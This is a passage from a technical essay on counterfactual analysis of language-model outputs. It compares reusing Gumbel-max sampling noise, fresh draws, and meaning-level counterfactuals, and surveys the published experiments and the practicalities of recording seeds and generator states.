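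One response is to report the whole range of counterfactual probabilities instead of picking a sampler. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) computes bounds on a counterfactual quantity across all the causal models that fit the data, and treats stability and monotonicity as optional constraints that can make the bounds much tighter. For the three tokens, this approach puts A's probability between 0 and 1 with no assumptions about the sampler, and between 0 and 1/3 if we assume stability. B's probability is between 0 and 2/3 without assumptions, and exactly 2/3 under stability. These ranges reflect what the token probabilities can establish, but they are wider than necessary for someone who can read the sampler's code.

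### The argument from choice theory

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a reason to single out Gumbel-max, which goes back to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In the model, each option has a fixed value for the chooser, a random fluctuation raises or lowers that value, and the chooser takes the option with the highest result. The fluctuations are independent and follow the same distribution, for which Thurstone used the normal distribution.

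Ravfogel and colleagues show that if a sampler works like Thurstone's chooser, with logits as the fixed values, and reproduces the softmax probabilities, then its fluctuations must be Gumbel noise when there are more than two tokens. Bell-curve noise would give the wrong probabilities. Softmax satisfies Luce's choice axiom, meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Top-k sampling relies on the same property, since the odds of A against B must stay the same if the cut-off removes C. The proof combines this property with John Yellott's 1977 theorem that, among Thurstone's models, only the one with Gumbel noise has it for every selection of options.

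The theorem is solid, but it applies only if we should think of a sampler as one of Thurstone's choosers. An inverse-transform sampler also reproduces softmax, but it isn't one of these choosers because it uses a single random number for all the tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their choice as an appeal to precedent. A better reason to use Gumbel-max is that it treats all tokens alike. Reordering the vocabulary doesn't change its counterfactuals, so at least they don't depend on the arbitrary numbering of tokens.

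### Trouble for Gumbel-max

Oberst and Sontag knew of no sampler besides Gumbel-max that was stable for every set of probabilities, and they left open whether one exists. Ravfogel and colleagues report that later work has found some, so Gumbel-max is not the only choice even if everyone agrees that the sampler must be stable.

Lorberbom and colleagues question whether a general principle should decide the matter. In their terms, every sampler implies a coupling, a rule that pairs the outcomes under one distribution with those under another. One natural goal is for the paired outcomes to match as often as possible, and Gumbel-max does not always achieve this. In the A, B, C example, it keeps the same token 85 percent of the time, averaged over everything the sampler might have drawn. Inverse transform in the order A, B, C does so 90 percent of the time, the most that any coupling allows. The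 order B, A, C gives 80 percent, and fresh draws give 37 percent. Gumbel-max falls short of that maximum because it sometimes changes A to C, even though A's probability is unchanged. Stability permits this because C's probability rose.

Lorberbom and colleagues prove that, for three outcomes, no single sampler (a function of distribution and noise) achieves the maximum agreement for every pair of distributions. Gumbel-max always achieves at least half of the maximum.

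They propose training the sampler for its purpose, which in their case is to estimate the difference between two treatments from as few paired draws as possible. This requires the differences within pairs to vary little. One of their designs first draws a hidden group, without looking at the probabilities, and then applies Gumbel-max with probabilities that depend on the group. Training adjusts this dependence while keeping the overall probabilities correct. In a test where each outcome's score was its place in the list, the differences had a variance of 8.1 with inverse transform, the lowest possible, and 14.0 with Gumbel-max. When the scores went up and down irregularly along the list, the variance was 0.91 with inverse transform, 0.50 with Gumbel-max and 0.21 with the trained sampler.

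This is a sensible way to choose a tool for estimating the average difference, which is the same under every coupling. But it gives no reason to believe that the paired outcome is what would have happened on a particular occasion. Lorberbom and colleagues concede that some will call their approach unprincipled, since no experiment can confirm or refute the choice. They reply that modellers have the freedom and the responsibility to pick a criterion that suits the task.

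Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models*, object to stability itself, arguing that it needs support from domain knowledge and can allow the kind of counterfactual it was meant to exclude. In their example, experts know that a treatment never makes anyone worse off, but stability can still allow that an untreated patient would have had a worse outcome with treatment.

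Some invented numbers show how this happens. Without treatment, the probabilities of a bad, fair and good outcome are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With treatment, they are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.65. One untreated patient had a fair outcome. Treatment multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by 0.75 but that of a fair outcome by only a third, because so many patients move up to good. Bad outcomes therefore become more likely relative to fair ones, so stability permits this patient's outcome to switch from fair to bad under treatment. Gumbel-max gives that switch a probability of 5 percent. Inverse transform in the order bad, fair, good gives it zero, and gives a 75 percent probability that the patient would have had a good outcome.

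So the sampler that looked arbitrary for a vocabulary is the better one when the outcomes have a natural order, such as grades from 1 to 5. If an improvement to an essay shifts the probabilities towards higher grades, we might well think it should never lower the essay's grade on the same draw, but Gumbel-max does not guarantee that. This objection has little force for most tokens, because they have no natural order.

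### Inferring the noise from a text

All of this assumes that we can hold the noise fixed, which is easy if the program kept a record of it. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise from it. This takes far less memory than storing a Gumbel value for every token in the vocabulary. Most texts come without such a record. For these, Ravfogel and colleagues developed hindsight sampling, which draws noise that could have produced the text.

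The crudest method would be to generate noise at random and throw it away unless it yields the observed token. That works, but slowly if the token was improbable. Hindsight sampling reaches the same result directly, using the fact that in Gumbel-max the size of the winning sum does not depend on which token wins. At each position in the text, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the preceding text to get the logits.
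2. Draw the winning sum, which belongs to the observed token, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(z(j)), where z(j) is the logit of token j.
3. Draw the sum for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, with everything above the winning sum cut off.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its sum. What is left is the noise.

The investigator then runs the changed model or prompt with this noise, and uses fresh noise for any positions past the end of the original text.

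In the A, B, C example, log-probabilities can stand in for logits, which makes the shift in step 2 zero. Suppose the winning sum for B is 0.4, and the draws for A and C, which must be lower, are 0.1 and −0.5. Subtracting the log-probabilities gives noise of about 0.79 for A, 1.60 for B and 1.11 for C. Under the other prompt, the sum for A is still 0.1, but the sum for B drops to just under 0 and the sum for C rises to about −0.1, so A wins. Another round of draws might leave B far enough ahead to win again. Over many rounds, the shares of wins for A, B and C under the other prompt approach 5/33, 2/3 and 2/11.

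Hindsight sampling draws from all the noise that would have led to the same text, rather than recovering the noise the program actually used. Two investigators with the same text and the same question can therefore get different continuations, both of them correct samples. The procedure also assumes that a Gumbel-max sampler produced the text. If an inverse-transform sampler produced it, the inferred noise comes from a process that never happened, and the counterfactual is about a different program with the same output distribution.

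### Experiments with reused noise

In September 2024, Chatzi and colleagues published the first of these experiments on language models. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for a short fantasy story about a captain. It wrote about Captain Lyra, who seeks a Golden Isle that grants a single wish. She finds treasure there, watches the isle fade away and ends up alone with her regrets. The researchers then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again.

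With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the old one after a few words and became about a sea goddess and eternal youth. With the original noise, it repeated the old story's wording as Maeve "sailed the seven seas" in search of an isle that grants one wish. It then diverged when Maeve wished for her lost love Eamon, who emerged from the mist, and the story ended happily. Chatzi and colleagues also tried other small edits, whose effects varied widely. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words, while renaming the ship introduced a storm and a rival captain.

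Since the noise was the same, the change of name must have altered the probabilities at some point. This conclusion holds for any sampler of the form f(D, U), but whether the story turns into a romance depends on which sampler is used.

For a broader test, they had Llama 3 and a second small model, Ministral-8B-Instruct, answer 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. They replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, for 4,000 interventions in all, and regenerated the text after each replacement. They compared the new and old endings by edit distance, the number of characters or other units that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. Reusing the noise gave endings closer to the original than fresh noise did. This held for both models and across a range of temperatures. It also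 held with top-p and top-k cut-offs, which can break stability because a third token may push the drawn one out of the permitted set.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran Llama 3 with an inverse-transform sampler. Reusing the noise again kept the endings closer to the original than fresh noise did, but not as close as with Gumbel-max. They read this as confirming what stability should achieve. The result does show that the choice of sampler matters for real text as well as toy examples. It can't show that the Gumbel-max endings are the true ones, because stability favours closeness to the original by design, and the inverse-transform endings are just as correct for a program that uses that sampler.

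The difference matters in another of their experiments, which looks for bias. Llama 3 invented census records for 114 people with an income. Chatzi and colleagues then changed each person's sex and regenerated what followed with the same noise. The median income was the same for the invented men and women, yet most of the men would have earned the same or less had they been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more had they been men. The average effect of such a change over many draws is the same under every sampler, but the number of people who would have earned less depends on how the sampler pairs each person with a counterpart. An auditor who reports that number therefore needs to name the sampler.

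In a paper first released in November 2024, Ravfogel and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the network, to test how precise common model-editing methods are. They applied MEMIT, which rewrites a single stored fact by adjusting some of the model's weights, to GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. One edit changed the Louvre's stored location from Paris to Rome, and another changed the koala's habitat from Australia to New Zealand. They also tested methods that steer a model's internal activity towards honesty or away from a gender, and ordinary instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

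For each pair of original and edited models, Ravfogel and colleagues generated 500 sentences from the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences, inferred the noise by hindsight sampling, and replayed it in the edited model. A perfectly precise edit would leave sentences on unrelated subjects unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent. Instruction tuning changed facts unrelated to following instructions, such as turning an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that small differences in word choice build up quickly over a sentence.

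They also collected 75 sentences in which the original model placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6 percent of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. When the city changed, other details often changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. Some of these changes may be side effects of the edit, and some may reflect the model's associations with Rome. As with Captain Maeve, that such changes occur shows that the edit altered the probabilities, but figures like 10 to 15 percent depend on both the edit and Gumbel-max.

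McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, later used the same technique as a writing tool, to try to show students an improved version of their own work that still resembles it. They treat a student's summary as if a language model had written it, infer the noise, and replay that noise with a prompt for a higher- or lower-scoring summary. A factor β sets the strength of the noise, and they used 0.1 for one set of student texts and 0.05 for another.

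Reusing the noise made the rewrites more similar to the students' texts, but their scores agreed less with the intended ones. On summaries of short reading passages, similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 means identical, while agreement between the intended score and an automatic grader's score fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. On longer essays by learners of English, similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.48, but agreement fell from 0.61 to 0.40. Four teachers compared the Gumbel Machine's summaries with those from a model simply instructed to make minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the Gumbel Machine's version closer to the original in 62 percent of cases. They found the two models' summaries about equally useful overall.

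These rewrites are counterfactuals only in a loose sense. Multiplying the Gumbel noise by 0.1 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.1, but the noise was inferred assuming a temperature of 1, so the rewrites come from a different sampler than the one assumed to have produced the original. Students also do not write by adding Gumbel noise to logits. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that people plan and revise, that Gumbel-max is a modelling choice, and that their results are counterfactuals for a stand-in model of the student. This may not matter to a teacher who wants a recognisable example, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what that student would have written.

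## What to hold fixed: the noise, the meaning or nothing

Suppose the model complies with the user's request about the locked filing cabinet 30 percent of the time, but would comply 60 percent of the time if the user added "It's mine, and I've lost the key." The user left that sentence out, and the model refused. How likely is it that the model would have complied if the user had included it?

Imagine again that a single random number decides the whole answer. The added sentence moves the boundary between refusal and compliance from 0.7 to 0.4. If we logged the number and it was 0.45, the model would certainly have complied. Without a log, we can infer from the refusal that the number was below 0.7. Three sevenths of that range lie above 0.4, so the probability of compliance is 43 percent. If we ignore the first chat and just run the longer prompt, the probability is 60 percent.

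Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues hold the recorded or inferred noise fixed, which leads to the answers "certainly" and "43 percent". Beckers holds nothing from the first chat fixed and answers "60 percent". *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) proposes holding fixed the meaning of what the model did instead of the noise behind its exact words.

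The main reason to hold the noise fixed is that otherwise it changes along with the prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues want a text and its counterfactual to form a minimal pair, in which every difference is due to the intervention. The 60 percent figure does not isolate the effect of the added sentence, because the model complies 30 percent of the time on a rerun of the original prompt.

### A fresh draw as the counterfactual

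Beckers begins with a user who asks a model for its favourite colour, gets the answer "Blue", and wonders what it would have said about its favourite food. Nobody can go back and ask the other question on that occasion, but anyone can ask it now. On what Beckers calls the simple semantics, this is all there is to finding the counterfactual answer:

P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*).

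The left side is the probability that the answer would have been y\* if the prompt had been x\*, given that the prompt was actually x and the answer was y. The right side is the ordinary probability of y\* as an answer to x\*, which doesn't depend on the actual prompt or answer. Although the two sides are equal, Beckers stresses that they mean different things, since the left is about what might have happened on a past occasion and the right is about what happens when someone runs the prompt.

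At temperature 0 nobody disputes this formula, because the answer is a function of the prompt. For higher temperatures, Beckers derives it using nondeterministic causal models. Such a model consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly cause which, and a probability distribution for each variable given its parents (its direct causes). It has no separate noise term. In a language model, the parents of each token are the prompt and all the earlier tokens.

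To ask a counterfactual question, we first update the model with what happened. Suppose a variable took the value v when its parents had the values pa. Beckers defines the updated probabilities as follows:

- given the same parent values pa, the variable takes the value v with probability 1;
- given any other parent values pa\*, its probabilities are the same as before the update.

So a chance process would have had the same outcome in the same circumstances, but its actual outcome is no evidence of what it would have done in different circumstances. The prompt is a causal parent of every token in the answer, so if the prompt changes, each token has its ordinary probabilities under the new prompt, and the whole answer is distributed like any other answer to that prompt.

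Beckers points out that this result depends on how language models work. In a dice game where the next position depends only on the current position and the roll, a game with a different opening could reach the same position on the same turn as the actual game, and the actual roll would then count again. A language model reads all of the preceding text at every step, so a changed prompt remains a parent of every later token.

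The simple semantics works for commercial language models whose samplers outsiders cannot inspect, and it always gives a single counterfactual probability. Deterministic causal models give a single probability only if the sampler is known. Beckers shows with a two-valued example that the probability can otherwise be anything from 0 to 1.

However, this precision comes only from assuming that the draws for two different prompts are independent. We could write a sampler for which this is true by computing each random number from the entire text so far and a secret number chosen for the occasion. The same prompt would then always give the same answer on that occasion, and any other prompt would give an unrelated one. But if a program fixes its random numbers before it receives the prompt, the simple semantics does not describe what the program would have done.

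### The same prompt, and one overwritten word

If the prompt stays the same, so do the parents of the first token, so that token keeps its actual value with probability 1. The same then holds for each later token in turn. So if the user had typed the same prompt, the model would certainly still have refused. Beckers states this property, which the literature on causation calls consistency.

A redraw of the same prompt still complies 30 percent of the time. Beckers's definition implies that a redraw shows what else the model could have said, not what it would have said, although the paper on language models does not put it this way. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers makes a similar point about a coin that Alice has flipped. A claim about what would happen if she flipped it again is a prediction about a future flip, not a counterfactual about this one.

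Those who hold the noise fixed agree that an unchanged prompt would give the same answer. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) notes that Gumbel-max, given the same logits, returns the observed outcome with probability 1. Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, takes the opposite view. Even if Alice did toss a coin and it landed heads, Barbero treats "if Alice had tossed the coin" as leaving both heads and tails open. On this view, a counterfactual supposes an outside intervention, and a toss caused by an outsider is not the toss that actually occurred.

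Beckers objects that if an intervention changes nothing, it should not change what we consider possible. This seems right, at least for a chat. The network receives the same tokens whether a user typed them or an investigator inserted them, so inserting the same tokens is no reason to make a new random draw.

But Beckers's definition also has an awkward consequence. With no edit, we are certain of the answer, but after even the smallest edit, such as "Hi" for "Hello", the actual run gives us no information about it. This conflicts with the intuition behind Morgenbesser's coin.

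Whether the greeting reopens the draw also depends on which variables we include. Chatzi and colleagues place the next-token distribution between the text and the token. If we add this variable to Beckers's model, it becomes the token's only parent. If a greeting leaves every distribution exactly unchanged, every token also stays the same, and the simple semantics fails for that greeting. This too is a deduction from the definition, not a result in Beckers's paper. The exception is narrow in practice, because few edits leave tens of thousands of probabilities exactly unchanged, and even a difference in the tenth decimal place would reopen the draw.

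The language-model paper deals only with changed prompts, but the general definition in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* also covers interventions in the middle of an answer. Under that definition, we update on what happened and then intervene. If someone overwrites "blue" with "purple" in Chatzi and colleagues' example about favourite colours, the earlier words stay because their parents haven't changed. The sampler redraws all the later words, since each has a parent that changed.

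Under Beckers's definition, the continuation "Thanks for asking. What is your favorite?" is a valid sample of what the model might have said after "purple". Chatzi and colleagues call it interventional and reserve the word "counterfactual" for the sentence about lavender, which reuses the noise. The two approaches disagree only when a word has changed. If someone overwrites "blue" with "blue", both keep the remark about the sea.

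### What counts as the same model

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, gives a general argument for treating chance as part of a causal step, such as the step from text to token, rather than as a separate variable. The argument concerns cases where no such variable seems to exist. In one example, a patient goes without treatment and does not recover. A deterministic model needs hidden values that settle whether she would have recovered with treatment, so it implies either that she certainly would have or that she certainly would not have. This is an instance of the conditional excluded middle, a principle Lewis rejected. Beckers agrees with the statistician Philip Dawid in rejecting universal determinism and unrealistic variables, but agrees with Pearl that a general theory of counterfactuals is still possible.

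This argument does not carry over well to samplers, whose random numbers are as real as anything else in the computer. For language models, Beckers therefore relies on a different argument, comparing three things people might mean by "the model".

The literal interpretation includes everything that runs, from the network and the sampling code to the pseudorandom generator and whatever sets its seed. All of this is deterministic, so Pearl's method applies, and the counterfactual answer depends on every detail of the implementation. The idealized interpretation leaves out the code that picks the token and treats the token as a truly random variable with the probabilities that the network computed. Beckers thinks this is the intended interpretation, and it leads to the simple semantics.

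To support this, Beckers imagines a program that uses the time it is run as its random seed. Someone runs it on a Tuesday and asks what it would most likely have said if the prompt had been different, then asks the same question but supposes that it had also been Wednesday. On the literal interpretation, the two questions can have entirely different answers, although the day seems irrelevant. Computer scientists face the same problem with programs that use randomness, and they usually define what such a program means by the probabilities of its outputs rather than by how its random number generator works.

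The example shows that we normally ignore the clock when we talk about what a model would say. Someone who wonders whether Claude would have recommended a different restaurant isn't thinking about the processor's clock. The example is less convincing for questions about a particular run. If we change only the prompt, it is still Tuesday. The answer might have been different on Wednesday, but that is no stranger than a coin landing differently when flicked harder. An operator investigating why one run gave dangerous instructions may well want to know what that run would have done with the same seed and a different prompt.

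According to Beckers, the Gumbel-based interpretation of Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues is neither the literal interpretation nor the intended one. Like the literal interpretation, it includes the details of a sampler. But it also assumes that replacing a model's sampler with Gumbel-max leaves the model the same, which makes sense only if those details do not matter.

This criticism is fair when an investigator infers Gumbel noise for a text that came from some other sampler. It is less fair when applied to the experiments of Chatzi and colleagues, who also generated the original answers with Gumbel-max, so their counterfactuals are what the same program would have produced. Beckers can reply that this program differs from the one most people use, and that its builders chose it because they wanted stable counterfactuals. Beckers says the same of Ravfogel and colleagues,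 but that overlooks their appeal to Thurstone's model of choice.

### Stability as an optional bias

Beckers agrees that counterfactual answers close to the original are sometimes useful, and shows how to get them without any noise variables. The investigator picks a set S of permitted outcomes, which may depend on what actually happened, and conditions the fresh draw on landing in it:

P(y\* | x\*, y\* is in S).

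This is the simple semantics if S contains every outcome, and a stable version of it if S contains only the outcomes that counterfactual stability permits. For example, if a variable has 1,000 equally likely values under both prompts, the simple semantics gives its actual value only a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring under the other prompt. The stable version gives it probability 1, because no other value has become relatively more likely.

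The stable version can give different probabilities from Gumbel-max. In another of Beckers's examples, outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and changing the input makes them 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The actual outcome was 1. Stability permits a switch to either of the others, so Beckers's method gives them their new probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, while Gumbel-max gives 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers thinks nothing in the observation justifies the extra probability for outcome 2 and sees it as a side effect of using a deterministic model.

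But conditioning on a permitted set has a side effect too, which shows up in the A, B, C example. The probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual prompt and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 under the other one. Here is what Beckers's stable version gives for each actual token:

| Actual token | How often it occurs | A under the other prompt | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |
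| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

If we ask what each actual token would have been under the other prompt and average the results, C comes up 48 percent of the time. But the model produces C for that prompt only 30 percent of the time. Pona and colleagues call the property that fails here interventional consistency and hold that any well-defined counterfactual method should have it. Gumbel-max and the simple semantics both do. The failure may not matter to someone who only wants a similar text, but it is a serious problem if the numbers are meant to be probabilities of what would have happened.

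Beckers also argues that stability is the wrong bias for explaining answers. People often explain a decision by finding a small change to the input that would have led to a very different output. In the cabinet example, adding the sentence about the lost key might be such a change. A method that favours answers close to the original makes these explanations harder to find. Beckers therefore suggests another permitted set. It contains only answers that differ a lot from the original, relative to the change in the prompt, and that are at least as likely under the new prompt as the original was under the old one.

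Throwing out similar answers could help to find examples of different ones, but it cannot measure how strongly a change of prompt affects the answer, because all the remaining answers are different whatever the change was. To find out whether the sentence about the key matters, we should compare the 60 percent compliance rate with the original 30 percent.

### Holding the meaning fixed

Pona and colleagues study language-model agents, which act by writing text. In their main example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods. It can face the bear by writing "1", hide by writing "2" or run away by writing "3", and it writes "2". The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle instead, where "2" means facing the lion and "1" and "3" are cautious.

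Some invented probabilities show how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the options have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the bear scene, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the lion scene. The agent wrote "2" in the bear scene. In the lion scene, "2" is more likely relative to both other options, so Gumbel-max with the same noise gives "2" again with certainty, which means the agent that hid from the bear would have faced the lion. As Pona and colleagues observe, reusing token noise favours the observed token whatever that token means in the new scene.

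Their alternative adds a variable Y for the meaning of an action in its scene, here whether it is cautious or courageous. It then takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the meaning from the scene and the observed meaning, without using the exact token.
2. Apply this noise to the new scene to get a probability for each meaning there.
3. Turn meanings back into actions. Within each meaning, every action is weighted by its ordinary probability in the new scene.

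Written out, the third step is

P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | s′, a′) · P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′),

averaged over the meanings y′, where s′ is the new scene and a′ an action in it.

In the example, the probability of caution is 0.7 with the bear and 0.5 with the lion. There are only two meanings, so if we draw the meaning with a stable sampler, a cautious agent stays cautious with probability 0.5/0.7, or 5/7. The two cautious options split this probability in the ratio 0.3 to 0.2.

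| In the lion scene | "1" (cautious) | "2" (face the lion) | "3" (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token noise, Gumbel-max | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh draw | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Same noise for the meaning | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The last row is the only one in which the agent's caution with the bear makes caution with the lion more likely. We would expect this of a person, because hiding from a bear is evidence of a cautious temperament, which they would bring with them to the jungle. But a model's weights already determine the probabilities in the lion scene, so if we know those probabilities, the agent's hiding from the bear is no further evidence of how cautious it is. If the agent had written "avoid dangerous animals" in notes that it carried into the jungle, the notes would be part of the new prompt, and a fresh draw would depend on them.

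The first step is also a problem when the scene and the action completely determine the meaning. Pona and colleagues' equations separate the noise behind the meaning from the noise that picks the action, and in this case there is no noise behind the meaning to infer. Read strictly, the three steps then give a fresh draw. To get the last row of the table, we have to treat the meaning as randomly drawn. But no part of the program draws a meaning, so this noise is the kind of unrealistic variable that Beckers objects to. With three or more meanings, we would also have to choose a sampler for them, and that choice would affect the answer.

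### The experiments on meaning

Pona and colleagues first tried their method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of choose-your-own-adventure games in which each choice is labelled for killing, deception, stealing and other harmful behaviour. The agent was OLMo-1B, a small open model. They report illustrative scenes but no overall score. In one scene the agent picked option "0", which led to physical harm. In the counterfactual scene, their method raised the probability of the options that also led to physical harm, while reusing the token noise raised the probability of "0".

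The counterfactual scene also had an option "3" that the original lacked. Pona and colleagues call the Gumbel noise for this token undefined and set it to 0 for the comparison. This seems avoidable, because a Gumbel-max sampler draws noise for every token in the vocabulary, including those not listed as options. The confusion over what "0" means is harder to avoid.

The other two tests used free text and had overall scores. In one, GPT-2 XL continued 250 short biographies, and the researchers then steered its internal activity from male towards female subjects. They wanted the profession to stay the same. For example, one original text was about a journalist, and so was the version that kept the meaning. The version that kept the token noise was about someone with a law degree, whom a classifier labelled an attorney.

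The second test used GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. The researchers replaced the last token of each prompt with the model's most likely alternative and tried to preserve the emotion of the continuation. They ran this test on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B.

In both tests they also had another model, GPT-4o mini, generate the categories. The table shows how often the most probable meaning changed, and how often the observed meaning became more likely than in a fresh draw.

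| Test and type of meaning | Meaning changed: same meaning / same token noise | Observed meaning more likely: same meaning / same token noise |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, profession | 4% / 40% | 98% / 59% |
| Biographies, invented topics | 12% / 38% | 98% / 73% |
| Reddit, emotion, GPT-2 XL | 2% / 32% | 96% / 68% |
| Reddit, emotion, Llama | 5% / 37% | 97% / 67% |
| Reddit, invented topics, GPT-2 XL | 27% / 54% | 87% / 48% |
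| Reddit, invented topics, Llama | 41% / 67% | 75% / 47% |

In 72 to 82 percent of cases, counterfactual texts from the same starting point were also more similar to one another with the new method. The steering towards female subjects still worked, and the mix of pronouns was about the same under both methods.

These results show that the method works as designed, but not that its answers are closer to what the model would have written, because answers that keep the meaning score higher and the method is built to keep it. The figures for token noise are more informative. For the invented topics on Reddit, reusing the noise made the original topic more likely in only about half of the cases, so the noise seems to have carried little information about the topic. Reusing the same random numbers therefore may not preserve the gist of an answer.

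### Who chooses the meaning

Someone has to decide which features of an answer count as its meaning. In Pona and colleagues' method, either an expert supplies the categories, as with professions and emotions, or a second language model finds them. That model, GPT-4o mini, reads a pool of texts sampled from both the original and the changed setting, divides them into topics, and assigns each text to one. A different pool could lead to different topics. An expert's categories are more stable, but the classifier that applies them can be wrong. On a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the profession classifier scored 0.85 and the emotion classifier 0.63.

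The choice of categories can reverse the result, even when the agent and the scenes stay the same. Suppose both cautious options in the lion scene involve moving away, and an investigator classifies actions by whether the agent stays where it is. Hiding from the bear and facing it then both count as staying, with a combined probability of 0.7. In the lion scene, only facing the lion counts as staying, with a probability of 0.5. The same calculation as before gives a 5/7 chance that the agent would have faced the lion, instead of 2/7.

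Pona and colleagues advise against categories that are too coarse or too fine. If all actions share one meaning, the observation rules nothing out and the method gives a fresh draw, as Beckers recommends. If every text is its own category, we still have to decide how to pair whole texts under two prompts. Between these extremes, the investigator chooses categories according to what they want to preserve. This is reasonable for someone who wants a biography with a different gender and the same profession, but it is a weak basis for a claim about what the agent would have done.

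The dispute hardly matters for forecasts of future behaviour. The next chat will have new noise, so we need the probabilities for a fresh draw. Reusing the noise gives the same probabilities when averaged over all the original answers, and Pona and colleagues prove that their method does too.

The methods can give different answers when the question is about a particular occasion. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* considers a user who has seen the outcome of a request to an agent and wonders what would have happened with a different phrasing. It models the user, the agent and its environment together, and uses the observed outcome to generate several candidate alternatives. Even someone who prefers a fresh draw for the agent's words has reason to use the observed outcome for the environment, since a server that was down at the time would have been down whatever the user wrote.

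| Question | Same noise | Fresh draw | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one answer: would this refusal have occurred with a different prompt? | Best choice if the noise and the sampler are known | Shows how the refusal rate changes, but not what this run would have done | Depends on the categories, and on noise that the program never drew |
| Forecasting behaviour: how often will the model refuse a new prompt? | Right on average, but needless work | Best choice | Right on average, but needless work |
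| Finding a minimal change: what would a similar text look like with one feature altered? | Best choice for keeping the wording, with a stable sampler | Usually gives an unrelated text | Best choice for keeping a topic or profession while the wording varies |

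## Reusing the same random draw in practice

Suppose an operator wants to know whether this particular refusal would have occurred if the user had mentioned owning the filing cabinet. To hold the noise fixed, the operator must run the longer prompt with the original random numbers, which requires having recorded them. On a busy server, the result also depends on the hardware and on which other requests the machine was handling at the time.

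### Seeds and generator states

A pseudorandom generator keeps a small internal state, usually a few integers. Whenever the sampler needs a number, the generator computes one from the state and then updates the state by a fixed rule. The seed sets the first state, so two runs with the same seed get the same numbers in the same order.

A Gumbel-max sampler needs a random number for every token in the vocabulary at every step. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, a 1,000-token answer takes 128 million random numbers, which would fill about half a gigabyte. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save only the random number generator's state at each token. In PyTorch, a state is 16 integers, so the whole answer requires 16,000 integers.

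Storing only the seed would take even less space, but it fails when someone edits the middle of an answer. In the example about favourite colours, the model wrote "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." If each word and full stop is one token, the second sentence begins with the seventh draw. The investigator changes "blue" to "purple" and submits the prompt and the edited first sentence as input, so the sampler doesn't draw those six tokens. If the generator restarts from the seed, the seventh token gets the noise that originally picked "My". With the saved states, the program can start at the seventh draw.

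Saved states do not help if the edit changes the number of tokens, because Chatzi and colleagues assign noise by position. If "purple" took two tokens, "It" would move to the eighth position and get the noise originally used to sample "is", and every later word would also be off by one. The investigator can shift the recorded noise so the words line up again, but then they are deciding which draws count as the same.

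Some newer samplers keep no state. The Gumbel-max routine in vLLM, an open-source program for running models, takes a seed and a token's position, so it can compute the noise for any position directly. This makes replay easy after an edit that doesn't change the prompt's length in tokens. But if a program counts positions from the start of the prompt, adding "It's mine, and I've lost the key" to the prompt shifts the answer's positions, so every token of the answer gets different noise even with the same seed.

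### Which sampler the software runs

If a program uses a Gumbel-max sampler, the Gumbel-max counterfactuals are what that program would have produced. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch's default sampler is a Gumbel-max sampler. The basic sampler in vLLM is one too, although its code looks different. It draws a number e from an exponential distribution for each token, divides the token's probability p by e, and picks the token with the largest result. The logarithm of p/e is log p − log e, and −log e follows the Gumbel distribution, so this is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each token's log p and picking the largest.

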